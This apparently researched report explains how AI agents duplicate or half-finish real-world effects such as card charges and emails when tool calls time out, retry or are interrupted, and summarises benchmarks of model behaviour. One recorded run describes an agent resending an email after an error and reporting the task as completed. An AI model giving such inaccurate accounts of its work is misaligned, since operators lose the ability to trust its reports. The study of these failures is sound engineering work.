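# Duplicate and partial effects when AI agents retry, time out or stop halfway

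## Why a failed tool call may already have taken effect

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model chooses actions and other programs carry them out. The model itself produces only text, so to charge a card or send an email it needs tools, which are functions that a developer describes to the model and connects to outside services. An effect is a lasting change that a tool call makes in such a service, such as a charge, a sent email or a new database row. Tool calls travel over networks, and a network failure can leave the agent unable to tell whether the effect happened. Trying again may then charge a customer twice, and giving up may leave the customer uncharged. Engineers met this problem long before language models, in distributed systems, where separate computers cooperate by exchanging messages.

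### The agent loop

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, trace the usual design of agents to ReAct, a framework in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions. The model reads the conversation so far and writes a proposed tool call, with the tool's name and arguments. The harness, the program around the model, turns the proposal into a request and sends it to the service. The service acts and sends back a response, which the harness adds to the conversation for the model to read before proposing the next step. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) follows a single invoice update along this path and adds that the saved result can outlast both the model's turn and the process that started it.

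Suppose a software company uses an agent to renew subscriptions. For one customer, the agent has to charge $1,200, extend the licence by a year and email a receipt, each through a call to a different service. If the agent stops after the charge, the customer has paid, but the licence is still about to lapse. This is a case of partial effects, where only some of a task's required effects have happened. If the agent charges the card twice, the extra charge is a duplicate effect, even if it is later refunded. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) counts every execution beyond the required number, including those the agent later reversed.

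The model learns about the effect of a tool call, such as a charge, only through the response. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues describe a tool call by the action *a*, the response *r*, and the state of the world before and after the call, *S* and *S′*. They call a tool atomic if *r* ≡ (*S* → *S′*), meaning that the response faithfully reports the change as a clear success or a clear failure. Much work on agents assumes that tools are atomic. But the action reaches the world along one path (the "effect channel", in their terms) and the response returns along another (the "response channel"), which can fail after the action has taken effect.

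### One charge, traced through the network

When a program calls a function on the same machine, it rarely has to work out whether a failed call took effect. *Challenges with distributed systems*, an Amazon Web Services essay, explains that code on one machine fails together. If the processor burns out, the function and the program that called it both stop, so no caller is left that needs to know the outcome. Across a network, the caller, the network and the service fail independently.

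The essay breaks a round trip into eight steps. In the first four steps of the renewal, the harness puts the charge request on the network, the network delivers it, the payment service checks that it is valid, and the service records the charge. In the last four, the service puts its reply on the network, the network delivers it, the harness checks that the reply makes sense, and the harness updates its own records, which for an agent means adding the result to the conversation. The card is charged at the fourth step, so a failure before then means no charge, but after a failure in any of the last four steps, the customer has been charged $1,200 and the agent has no sign of it.

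Some failures show that the action did not happen. If the service's machine refuses the connection, the request cannot have arrived, and the harness can safely send it again. *Advanced error handling*, a developer guide from the payment company Stripe, lists invalid parameters and rate limits among the errors that occur before execution begins. But a timeout means only that the harness stopped waiting after, say, 30 seconds, so it doesn't show whether the card was charged. AWS labels this result UNKNOWN and gives the example of a bank withdrawal. On one machine the withdrawal either succeeds or fails, but over a network the code must handle a third result, and it isn't obvious what it should do next. An explicit error can also leave the outcome unclear. Stripe tells developers to treat an HTTP 500, the general code for a fault inside the service, as indeterminate because the operation may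 have taken effect before the fault. A result is an ambiguous outcome if the harness could have seen it whether or not the action happened.

### Five hidden outcomes

Li distinguishes five possible states behind a response. The table applies them to the charge, assuming that the payment service treats every request as a new one.

| What happened to the request | What the harness sees | If the agent stops | If the agent sends the charge again |
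|---|---|---|---|
| The service never executed it | Timeout | No charge | One charge |
| The service executed it, but the response got lost | Timeout | One charge | Two charges |
| It is still in flight and will execute later | Timeout | One charge, after a delay | Two charges |
| The service executed only part of it | Timeout | Card charged, invoice still open | Card charged twice |
| The service executed it twice | Success | Two charges | Nothing prompts another attempt |

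The second row is a lost acknowledgement, the textbook case. The third is a late commit, in which the request is held up between the harness and the card, perhaps in a queue inside the service, and takes effect after the harness has stopped waiting. The fourth is a partial effect, as when one request should both debit the card and mark the invoice as paid, but the service crashes after the debit. In Li's example, the service inserts the first half of a batch of database rows before the timeout. The fifth row comes from redelivery, in which the transport delivers two copies of one request to the service. This produces no error, so an agent that takes precautions only after errors will not take them here.

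Li calls two hidden states *s* and *s′* observation-equivalent for a response *o* if *P*(*o* | *s*) = *P*(*o* | *s′*) and every query made before the effect becomes visible returns the same result in both states. For a timeout, the states "never executed", "executed, response lost" and "still in flight" are observation-equivalent, so a rule that takes only the response as input must give the same answer in all three.

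Li built LIMBO, a sandbox of six simulated services in which an agent sees the same response to a timed-out request, byte for byte, whether or not the request took effect. Li then tested whether agents could still tell the two cases apart. The agent's first action after the timeout was the same in 87% of 136 matched pairs of worlds that differed only in whether the request had taken effect. Two independent runs of the same world agreed in 82% of 272 pairs, so the hidden difference had no detectable influence on what the agents did. The simulator was designed to produce this result. A real service might give hints, such as a more specific error message, but a caller cannot rely on getting them.

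### Why the caller has to choose a risk

Engineers describe the possible behaviours by how often an action may happen. *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, a page of AWS design guidance, defines them by what the caller does. *At most once* means that the harness sends the charge request a single time, whatever comes back. No retry can charge the customer again, but the company may never be paid. *At least once* means that the harness keeps sending the request until it receives a confirmation. The company is paid if the service eventually answers, but the customer may be charged two or three times. *Exactly once* means that the customer is charged one time. AWS calls the first two relatively simple and the third difficult. Even at-most-once sending does not prevent redelivery, and the same guidance warns that a message queue may deliver a message twice when the sender published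 it once.

After a timeout, a caller working alone cannot guarantee that a request takes effect exactly once, because it cannot tell which of several possible situations caused the timeout and must respond to all of them in the same way. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) replays a single recovery decision in three cases that fit the same evidence: the original request has ended without effect, it is still running, or it has finished but a query does not yet show it. An unprotected repeat creates a duplicate in the last two cases, while doing nothing creates an omission in the first. The benchmark weights the three cases equally only for scoring, so "two in three" is not an estimate of how often real retries go wrong.

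Whether to repeat the charge depends on the chance *p* that the original has happened or still will, the harm *D* of a double charge and the harm *O* of a missed one. Repeating does *pD* harm on average and stopping does (1 − *p*)*O*, so repeating is better only when *p* < *O*/(*O* + *D*). If a double charge does three times the harm of a missed one, the agent should repeat only when it puts *p* below one quarter. But the agent can't work out *p* from a timeout, and in practice people decide by the harms alone. AWS documentation for software that runs long workflows recommends at-most-once execution for charging a card or sending a one-off text message, and at-least-once execution for operations that are safe to repeat. For the renewal, at-most-once execution protects the customer's card, but some renewals will stall until somebody looks into them.

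Checking first whether the charge exists can often improve on this choice, though Li proves that no amount of checking settles every case.

### Exactly-once delivery and exactly-once effect

Adding confirmations does not remove the dilemma. If the payment service confirms every request it receives, the confirmation may get lost, so the service cannot be sure that the harness received it unless the harness confirms it in turn. That message may get lost as well, and however many confirmations are added, the last one goes unconfirmed. This is the Two Generals Problem. The Main Thread's newsletter article *Message queues delivery guarantees demystified* draws the usual conclusion from it that no protocol can guarantee exactly-once *delivery* over an unreliable network.

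The impossibility argument does not rule out an exactly-once *effect*, such as a single charge on a customer's card. With at-least-once delivery, the service may receive the same request three times and still charge once, provided that it can match the repeats to the original. Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes how this works at Stripe. The caller attaches a unique identifier (an idempotency key) to the request, and the service answers a repeat with the stored result instead of charging again.

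This requires cooperation from the service that performs the effect, and an intermediary does not replace that cooperation. Brooker (2014), in a blog post about queues that claim exactly-once behaviour, doubts that any neat solution exists for side effects in general. For example, a queue might hand the job "email the receipt" to one worker exactly once. The worker still has to call the mail service, which the queue's guarantee doesn't cover, and that call can time out like any other. An agent's chances of avoiding duplicate or partial effects therefore depend heavily on the tool contract, meaning what the tool guarantees about repeats, queries, delays and undoing.

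### Operations that are safe to repeat

Some operations are idempotent, meaning that running them twice has the same effect as running them once, so it matters little whether a failed call took effect before a retry. Setting an account's status to "active" is idempotent, but adding $10 to its balance is not. Formally, an operation *f* is idempotent if *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for every state *x*. MDN's *Idempotent*, a reference page for web developers, lists the HTTP methods PUT and DELETE as idempotent, while POST and PATCH are not guaranteed to be.

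Whether the renewal is safe to repeat depends on how the tool phrases the request. If the request is "extend by one year", repeating it after a lost acknowledgement gives the customer two years. If it is "set the expiry date to 31 December 2027", the agent can repeat it without changing the result. The charge and the receipt can't be rephrased as naturally, since each successful call creates a new charge or a new email.

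Idempotence makes an operation safe to repeat as long as nothing else has changed the same data in between. Suppose an agent sets an account to active, the response gets lost, and an employee then suspends the account for suspected fraud. If the agent repeats "set status to active", it lifts the suspension. The same can happen without a retry if the agent's original request commits late, after the employee has suspended the account.

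### Reads that lag behind

After a timeout, an agent can ask the service whether the effect exists, but this query, known as a read-back, can miss a recent effect because many services answer from a copy of their data that lags behind the original. In Li's notation, a read at time *t* shows only the effects that took place before *t* − λ, where λ is the lag. LIMBO's simulated mail service has a lag of 120 seconds. If the agent emails the receipt at noon, loses the response and searches the Sent folder at 12:01, it finds nothing, although the customer already has the email. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues point out that the agent then sends an unnecessary second receipt.

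A search for the email can come back empty because of a lagging read, where the email has gone out but the search does not show it yet, or a late commit, where the email has not gone out yet but will. Waiting two minutes before searching again fixes the lagging read if the lag is known to be shorter than that. It fixes the late commit only if the email goes out early enough in those two minutes for the search to show it.

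### What changes when the caller is an agent

The problems described so far apply equally to conventional software. But conventional retry code usually resends the same request, whereas an agent writes each tool call anew, so its second attempt may have a reworded receipt, a new invoice reference or a changed identifier. Li found two retries in which the agent had made up a new idempotency key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both ended in a duplicate. These were only two cases among several hundred retries, but the new key defeated a protection that would otherwise have worked. The wording of the prompt can also affect whether an agent recovers safely. When Liu and colleagues kept a tool's stated guarantees fixed and changed only how the prompt described a superfluous key, one of the three GPT-5.6 models they tested recovered safely far less often.

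An agent can also lose track of what it has done. It knows about the charge only from the text of its conversation, so if a new session starts without that text, the agent has no reason to think the charge took place. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for office work, therefore recommends keeping records across sessions so that resumed work does not repeat earlier edits. The same problem arises when an agent is restored to a saved state. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) models payment systems, mailboxes and databases as external systems that do not roll back with the agent. If the renewal agent is restored to a point before the charge, its conversation shows the subscription as unpaid even though the card has already been debited $1,200.

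An agent can also decide to try again after reasoning about the failure. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues discuss methods that have a model reflect on a failure and revise its plan, which help when the agent picked the wrong tool or arguments. They note that when a payment went through and only the response was lost, a retry only duplicates the payment. The revised plan may not look like a retry. An agent that reads "charge failed: timeout" might send the customer a payment link instead, and a limit on repeated calls to the charging tool would not prevent a second $1,200 payment.

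## Where repeated calls and half-finished work come from

Other parts of an agent besides the model can resend a request. The harness, the client library it uses to reach the service, and the queue or workflow engine that started the run may each have their own retry rule, and most have no record of what the others have already sent. Partial effects arise when a run stops between steps. If one of these parts then restarts the work from an earlier point, it can repeat effects that have already happened.

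### Layers that can repeat a call

The client library, or software development kit (SDK), turns a function call into an HTTP request. The SDKs that AWS provides for its own services make up to three attempts per request by default. AWS's *Retry behavior* classifies a network timeout as a transient error, so the SDKs try again after one, even though the first request may have taken effect. They never repeat a request that failed validation, because sending it again could not change the outcome. The library returns one result or one error to the rest of the agent, however many requests it sent.

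The harness may then retry the whole tool call. LangChain, which publishes open-source software for building agents, offers a component that retries a failed tool call twice by default. The component counts each call as one attempt, even though the client library may have sent three requests during it.

A workflow engine can also restart the entire step that contained the call, as LangGraph, LangChain's framework for agents built as a graph of steps, does on a retry. LangChain's *Fault tolerance* warns that the framework discards whatever the failed attempt wrote to the agent's saved state but does not undo payments or emails, which lie outside that state. Suppose one step charges the card and then extends the licence. If the licence call times out, the retry starts by charging the card again, and the saved state contains no record of the first $1,200 charge. An example in LangChain's documentation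 shows three attempts as the default for a step with a retry policy. Code inside a step can read the current attempt number. But a reply to *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a question Anthony posted on LangChain's forum, said that a step has no supported way to find out that it is running again after a pause.

Queues restart whole jobs in much the same way. If a worker takes the job "renew this subscription", charges the card and crashes before reporting back, the queue hands the job to another worker. The queue records that nobody confirmed the job, but not how far the first worker got. Redelivery can also produce a duplicate when no worker has crashed, and a read-back made before the duplicate arrives cannot detect it.

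Some agents delegate parts of a task to other agents. If a coordinating agent tells one sub-agent to renew the account and another to settle the open invoice, both may charge the card without any error or retry, because each sub-agent's conversation contains only its own calls. *Agent Mesh* (2026) points out that existing workflow engines prevent duplicate effects only for operations that developers have listed in advance, and a delegating agent has no such list of what its sub-agent will do. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends passing a job identifier to each sub-agent, because steps that do not receive it can repeat the work.

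Finally, the harness may receive the same call twice from the model's side. In *Multimodal Live API (v1beta) triggers identical tool calls twice in rapid succession*, a post on Google's developer forum, marcelo7 reported receiving the same function name and arguments twice within milliseconds to seconds, which could create duplicate calendar events. The developer worked around this by ignoring identical requests that arrived within about three seconds of each other. This is one user's report, and it does not establish whether the model generated the call twice or the interface sent it twice.

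### Repeats after an ordinary programming error

An agent that writes code can repeat several calls at once, even when no response is lost. It might write a block that puts a product in a shopping cart, creates a delivery address and places an order. If the order fails, the product is already in the cart and the address already exists, but the agent gets an error for the whole block and often rewrites and reruns all of it.

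In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined 13,988 recorded runs of AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications that agents operate by writing Python. They found 1,897 blocks of code that had failed after at least one write, and in 70.6% of them the agent issued the writes again. Repeating a write can be correct, for example when the agent has emptied the cart in the meantime. To measure harm, they drew 200 cases from a slightly larger version of this set, replayed them and compared the databases before and after. They confirmed that writes had taken effect before the failure in 145 cases, and could judge the outcome in 143 of those. In 30 of the 143, the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. Weighted to represent the full set, the rate was 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%.

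Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries duplicated an effect. The other ten deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for, and some of these may have been planning errors that would have happened anyway. Nearly all of the 143 confirmed cases come from AppWorld's shopping application, and 77 come from a single model, gpt-oss-20b, so the rate may not carry over to other services or newer models. The study's strength is that its failures arose naturally, whereas most of the experiments on duplicate effects inject faults deliberately. Trofimov and Novikov know of no earlier work that sampled such natural failures and judged the harm of the recovery.

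### How the attempts multiply

Retries at different layers multiply. Suppose the payment service's client library makes up to three attempts, the harness runs a failing tool up to three times, and the model calls the tool once more after the final error. The conversation shows two tool calls, but the harness has run the tool six times and the payment service may have received 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 requests. If it receives all 18 and treats each as a new payment, the customer pays $21,600 instead of $1,200. If the surrounding step can also run three times, the maximum rises to 54 requests.

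An agent reaches the maximum number of calls only if every attempt fails, which almost never happens when failures are rare and independent. If 2% of responses get lost, the chance of losing three in a row is eight in a million. Long runs of repeats come from persistent faults, such as a harness that waits five seconds for a payment service that normally takes eight. Every attempt then times out but still charges the card. AWS's SDKs limit these repeats with a quota that blocks further attempts when retries keep failing.

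A cap on the agent's turns does not limit these requests. Transport-level retries run in software below the agent and use none of its turns, as Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) note in *UndoBench*, a benchmark of how agents recover from failures. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* recommends retrying at only one level, which in the example means finding a default retry setting at another level and switching it off. No such setting controls the model's own decision to try again. The next section covers experiments that measured the harm of automatic client retries.

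### What interrupts a task

A crash can stop the harness at any point. After a restart, the harness continues from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's state. LangGraph saves checkpoints between steps, not within them, so the saved state omits anything that happened after the last checkpoint.

A run can also stop at a planned limit. Developers cap the number of steps or tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) to control costs, and the renewal agent may reach the cap just after charging the card. The model itself can also cut a run short. In one of Sah and colleagues' experiments, the simulated services suppressed every duplicate, but 4 of 762 runs still failed because the model produced an invalid response later in the task.

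When a user cancels a run, a request already sent to the payment service may still go through. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested this in six open-source agent frameworks, using small programs that involved no model and logged when each effect happened. In all six, at least one way of running a tool allowed the effect to happen after the caller had seen the cancellation. In the five Python frameworks, the tools that did this ran on a separate thread. Tools that used Python's own mechanism for interruptible tasks stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. Whether cancelling prevents a charge can therefore depend on how the tool is run, which the user never sees.

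If an agent pauses for an approval that never comes, the task stays half done until someone intervenes. LangChain says that LangGraph waits indefinitely for an answer, so if the agent charges the card and then asks a manager to approve the licence extension, the customer may have paid for a licence that lapses. Resuming after approval can also cause duplicates, because LangGraph reruns the paused step from its beginning, including everything before the pause. LangChain warns that this can create duplicate records and advises developers to put such effects after the pause or in a separate step.

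Khan also found that in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, the request paused only its own branch, while an action in a parallel branch went ahead. A manager may therefore reject the charge after the agent has already extended the licence.

A step may also fail permanently. If the licence service rejects the extension because the customer's account no longer exists, retrying will not help. The agent then has to leave the charge in place, undo it or ask a person what to do.

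### Five points in time

The effects of an interruption depend on when it happens. Sah and colleagues distinguish five possible points of interruption around a single change to an outside system. The table applies them to the renewal and adds typical causes.

| Point in time | Typical causes | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Refused connection, step limit, missing approval, permanent refusal | Nothing from this step, though effects of earlier steps remain |
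| During the change | Crash inside the service | Part of the change, such as a debited card with an open invoice |
| After the change, before the acknowledgement | Lost response, cancellation while waiting | A complete charge that the harness cannot confirm |
| After the acknowledgement, before the checkpoint | Crash of the harness | A complete charge that is missing from the saved record |
| During compensation | Timeout or crash while refunding | A charge, and a refund that may or may not exist |

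Each point describes only one change, so a run can stop at a safe point for the current call and still leave the task half finished. If a run reaches its step limit just before the licence call, that call clearly wasn't made, but the charge from the previous step remains.

Sah and colleagues tested the first three points on simulated services for payments, databases, cloud systems and similar tasks. The agents in the main comparison used Gemini 3.8 Flash or GLM-5.2, and the simplest recovery method repeated a failed call up to three times. In the four workflows that allowed a comparison of all three points, this method recovered correctly in 77% of trials when the fault came before the change, in 43% when it came after the change but before the acknowledgement, and in none of 310 trials when it came during the change. These figures include only trials in which the same agent had completed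 the task when no fault occurred.

A change that stops midway is harder to repair because it can leave behind files or data that block the next attempt or mislead the agent. In the Git workflow, a leftover lock file made later commands fail. In the storage workflow, the ordinary query for a file did not show the parts of an unfinished upload, so even an agent that checked first uploaded the file again. Simple retrying created duplicates in 82.5% of all trials with a fault during the change.

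The rate for lost acknowledgements was 58% across twelve workflows and 53% in the original study, which used two small Llama models. These averages depend heavily on which services the benchmark includes. In the Llama study, simple retrying produced a duplicate in all 400 trials on five workflows whose services had no protection against repeats, and in none of the trials on a database whose rules blocked the second change.

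The benchmark does not test the last two points. Sah and colleagues' harness could not faithfully reproduce a crash between the acknowledgement and the checkpoint, but Khan reported a related fault to LangGraph's developers. In one of its storage modes, the framework could save a finished step's results and the next checkpoint in either order. After a crash at the same moment, one machine repeated the step and its outside effects, while another did not. Several other developers reproduced the duplicate.

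### How small failure rates add up

Two calculations with assumed rates show how quickly rare failures accumulate. Suppose that 2% of writes lose their acknowledgement, that the harness retries all of these, and that the services treat every repeat as a new request. If the losses are independent, the chance of at least one duplicate in 20 writes is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

For the three writes of a single renewal, it is about 6%. Losses tend to cluster during outages, so at the same average rate, fewer runs would contain a duplicate, but those runs would contain more of them.

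For partial effects, suppose that a task has ten steps with one effect each, and that each step fails for good with probability 1%. The run then stops early in about 9.6% of cases. A failure at the first step leaves nothing behind, however, so partial effects require the first step to succeed and one of the other nine to fail:

0.99 × (1 − 0.99⁹) ≈ 0.086.

About 8.6% of runs stop with partial effects, unless something undoes the completed steps. For the three-step renewal, the figure is about 2%. Only tasks with several writes carry this risk, but they appear to be common. Khan counted 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks that require at least two consequential writes in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service.

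### Documented cases

Khan searched the public issue trackers of the six frameworks and confirmed 13 user reports, on the trackers of LangGraph, its JavaScript version and LlamaIndex. Six describe work running again after a pause or restart, including one run that resumed from the beginning. Two concern cancellation, and in one a LlamaIndex handler ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or had timed out. The other five concern approvals in parallel branches, and none describes an unapproved action taking place. A separate thread on LangChain's forum, *Twice execution of agent when using the interrupt*, describes an agent step that ran a second time after a pause, although the visible result was another generated message, not a repeated payment.

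Khan treats the 13 reports as a lower bound, not a rate. LangGraph has the largest tracker and so dominates the search, and an operator who never notices that an action happened too early has no reason to report it. Vendor documentation confirms that the mechanisms exist, but not how often customers encounter them. AWS, for instance, assigns a high risk level to running agents without protection against repeats but gives no figures.

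Some evidence points the other way. Trofimov and Novikov cite an analysis of 95 failed runs by groups of agents, none of which had changed a shared or third-party system. No one has reliably measured how often deployed agents cause duplicate or partial effects, or how much money these have cost.

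## What agents do when they cannot tell whether an action happened

Li deliberately caused faults in 25,930 episodes, each a single attempt at one task in the LIMBO sandbox, and watched what the agents did next. Agents built on the strongest models almost never duplicated an action after a lost acknowledgement, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still in flight, the same agents duplicated the action more than half the time.

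### How an experiment counts duplicates

LIMBO tests each agent in pairs of worlds that look identical to it. In one, a request to send a customer a receipt never ran. In the other, the request ran but the response got lost. An agent that always retries sends two receipts in the second world, while an agent that always moves on leaves the customer with none in the first. To do well in both, an agent has to find evidence of what happened or make it harmless to repeat the request.

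A hidden ledger records every effect as it occurs, and a program does the grading by comparing the ledger with what the task required, without using a language model.

Many benchmarks check only the final state, which can hide a duplicate. If a grader checks only whether a $1,200 charge exists, two charges pass. A stricter grader might require exactly one valid charge, but an agent that charges twice and refunds one charge still passes. For each required effect *j*, Li therefore counts how often the service executed it (*x*ⱼ) and how many copies remain at the end (ℓⱼ). The task succeeds if every ℓⱼ reaches the required count and the agent has damaged no unrelated record. Exactly-once success also requires that no *x*ⱼ exceeds that count. A refunded double charge gives *x* = 2 and ℓ = 1, so the task succeeds without exactly-once success.

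*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) likewise recommends checking the history of effects, because a correct final state can conceal an extra irreversible action. For example, in Retinraj's *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026), 10 of 12 recorded runs appeared complete, but only 8 counted as complete after an audit of the agents' actions.

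Counting only duplicates would mislead in the other direction by rewarding agents that never retry. LIMBO guards against this by including worlds in which nothing happened. In those worlds, agents completed the task in 99% of episodes and created a duplicate in 0.6%.

An agent can also get a correct result by luck. Liu and colleagues score whether the evidence justified a retry separately from the retry's outcome. In one of their test conditions, 41 of 120 replayed outcomes ended with exactly one effect and a finished recovery. In 11 of those 41, the retry was unjustified and avoided a duplicate only because the original request happened to have failed.

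### LIMBO's tasks and faults

The six services handle social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Li wrote twelve task templates for them and filled each with different customers, products and amounts. In one template, which is almost the same as the renewal, the agent has to charge a customer for an upgrade, update a database row and send an email. Every instruction ends with a request that each action happen exactly once.

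Only billing and one social platform accept idempotency keys. Most services let the agent look up recent actions, sometimes with a delay, but one social platform has no way to list posts. The agent can also wait, or ask a simulated operator who knows the true outcome of every failed write and answers after 15 simulated minutes. At the end, the agent files a report with a status and a list of operations it is unsure about.

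The twelve fault modes fall into these groups:

- Four timeouts: a request that never runs, a lost acknowledgement, a late commit after 90 seconds, and a late commit after anything from 40 seconds to two hours.
- Two server errors with the same HTTP 500 message, one with the effect and one without.
- A timeout halfway through a batch, and a redelivery that returns an ordinary success.
- Four errors that correctly indicate that nothing happened: a temporary refusal, a rate limit, a lasting outage and a rejection because a field has a new name.

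Each fault occurs on a particular call, so every model faces the same problem at the same point. The main experiment included 7,484 episodes and used every fault mode except the timeout with the widely varying delay.

### Results by model

Li classes six of the nine models as frontier models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. After a lost acknowledgement, these six created a duplicate in 0.5% of episodes, compared with 18% for the two weaker models, GPT-5.4 mini and MAI-Code 1.1 Flash. When the service returned a 500 error although the effect had happened, the rates were 8% for the frontier models and 47% for the weaker two.

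The table's "Read-back can settle it" column combines lost acknowledgements, misleading 500 errors and partial batches. The last column covers all faults, including those where nothing happened. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Model | Duplicates: read-back can settle it | Duplicates: late commit | Duplicates: redelivery | Exactly-once success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% (0–9) | 25% (13–42) | 74% | 79% |
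| GPT-6 Sol | 0% (0–9) | 46% (30–63) | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% (0–10) | 65% (48–79) | 74% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% (0–9) | 68% (51–82) | 74% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% (6–29) | 59% (42–75) | 74% | 69% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% (4–24) | 72% (55–85) | 75% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% (11–37) | 71% (54–84) | 75% | 71% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% (28–59) | 70% (52–83) | 75% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% (68–92) | 84% (66–93) | 85% | 51% |

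GPT-4.1 completed only 87% of its planned episodes because of a usage limit, and Li leaves it out of the pooled rates.

The frontier models did well after a lost acknowledgement because they usually checked whether the action had happened before acting again. Agents seem more likely to skip this check after a 500 error than after a timeout. In one recorded run, GPT-5.4 mini emailed a release announcement and received a 500 error, even though the email had been sent. It immediately sent the email again and reported the task as completed.

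When a write commits late, checking for it before retrying does not work, and the frontier models' duplicate rate rises to 56%. Of 297 episodes in which an agent repeated the write within a minute, 69% ended in a duplicate. All 123 episodes in which the agent waited at least a minute before repeating it also ended in a duplicate, nearly all of them on services with delayed read-backs.

Suppose the agent sends the receipt at 12:00:00, the harness times out at 12:00:30, and the email goes out at 12:01:30. The agent knows that the Sent folder can lag by two minutes, so it waits two minutes after the error and searches at 12:02:30. The email will not appear in the folder until 12:03:30. The agent finds nothing and sends a second receipt, because it allowed for the folder's lag but not for the delay in sending the email.

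GPT-6 Astra's late-commit rate of 25% is well below that of most other models. Li does not isolate the reason, but it may be that Astra is less inclined to retry. In one published run, after a LinkedIn post timed out, Astra escalated, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 posted again. Across the 84 late-commit episodes where agents never repeated the write, 99% ended with exactly-once success.

The models hardly differ under redelivery, because the agent gets no error to react to. The frontier models' duplicate rate is 74%. The other 26% roughly matches the share of test writes that are idempotent or accept an idempotency key, so the outcome depends mostly on which write is redelivered.

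These rates apply after a fault has occurred, and Li chose how often to inject each fault. Late commits may be rare in real services, but a frontier model was roughly a hundred times as likely to duplicate an action after a late commit as after a lost acknowledgement. The two faults would therefore cause about the same number of duplicates in a service with a hundred lost acknowledgements for every late commit.

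The small number of templates limits how finely the table can rank the models. Episodes from the same template tend to turn out alike, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand unrelated tasks. Li widens the intervals to allow for this, so even a model with no observed duplicates has an upper limit of 9%. Under late commits, the gap between Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 is larger than this uncertainty, but the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is not. All models ran through one gateway with its default settings, and a different reasoning setting might change their behaviour.

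### When having no read-back was safer

Frontier agents duplicated fewer writes when they had no read-back, or way to look up a write. Without one, they duplicated 13% of writes whose effect had happened or was still to come. The rate was 28% for non-idempotent writes with an up-to-date read-back and 31% for those with a delayed one.

When agents had no read-back to check whether an action had happened, they asked the operator in 87% of episodes. When they had one, they usually checked for themselves and trusted an empty result, even if the request was still pending. Li concludes that a read-back that misses recent or pending effects was worse than none.

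That conclusion depends on LIMBO's operator, who always tells the truth, and on a single social platform, the only service without a read-back. A company might not get the same benefit if its staff take a day to answer or cannot see the payment provider's records.

### How much depends on the model, the tool contract and the harness

Li fitted a statistical model that predicts duplicates from the language model, the tool contract and the type of fault. McFadden's pseudo-*R*² measures how much these factors improve the prediction:

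*R*² = 1 − ln *L*(with the factors) / ln *L*(without them),

where *L* is the likelihood of the observed results. The value is 0 if the factors do not help and approaches 1 as the predictions become nearly certain. To divide the improvement among the factors, Li used Shapley shares, which average what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could enter the model.

| | Read-back can settle the fault | Read-back cannot settle it | All together |
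|---|---|---|---|
| Share due to the language model | 53% | 8% | 9% |
| Share due to the tool contract | 30% | 81% | 36% |
| Share due to the type of fault | 18% | 10% | 56% |
| Pseudo-*R*² | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

A better model therefore helps most after a lost acknowledgement, where good judgement can be enough. After a late commit or redelivery, the outcome depends mainly on the features the service offers. When Li gave every write an optional key, the duplicate rate across the tested faults fell from 28% to 4%.

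The shares depend on which models and services were tested. If all the models were equally careful, the language model's share would be zero, however much care mattered. In a further experiment with only frontier models, that share fell from 53% to 39% for the faults that a read-back can settle. Li preregistered only the pooled analysis and split the faults into two groups afterward, so the split needs to be confirmed on new data. The split has a clear rationale, though, because a read-back cannot reveal an effect that has not happened yet.

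A further experiment compared a minimal harness with three products: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent and OpenAI Codex CLI. Their duplicate rates ranged from 26% to 30%. With GPT-5.6 Sol in all four, the exactly-once success rate was between 70% and 72%. The harness accounted for 3% of the explained variance where a read-back could show whether the action had happened, and none where it could not. Li had predicted at least 10%.

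The experiment held constant much of what distinguishes these products. Each started in an empty directory with the same added instructions and could use only LIMBO's tools. The result suggests that their ordinary prompts and agent loops have little effect on duplicates, but it does not cover everything a harness can do. Automatic retries, for instance, had a large effect when Li tested them separately.

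### Automatic retries

Li added a layer that retried requests up to three times if they timed out, returned a server error or were rate-limited, as many client libraries do by default. Across four models, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 77% to 51% and MAI-Code 1.1 Flash from 59% to 48%.

The better models lost more because the layer retried before they could check whether the first attempt had worked. If the response to the receipt email is lost, the layer sends the email again and passes the second response to the model. The model receives an ordinary success response, so it has no reason to check the Sent folder, which is how it had kept its duplicate rate near zero.

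By other measures, the automatic retries looked like an improvement. Task success, which ignores extra copies, stayed at 100% for all four models. The average episode took 6.6 tool calls instead of 8.7 and used about 30% fewer tokens. A developer who tracked only these measures would have good reason to leave the retries on.

The harm came from repeating ambiguous outcomes. A layer that retried only rate limits and temporary refusals left exactly-once success essentially unchanged.

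### Instructions and irreversible actions

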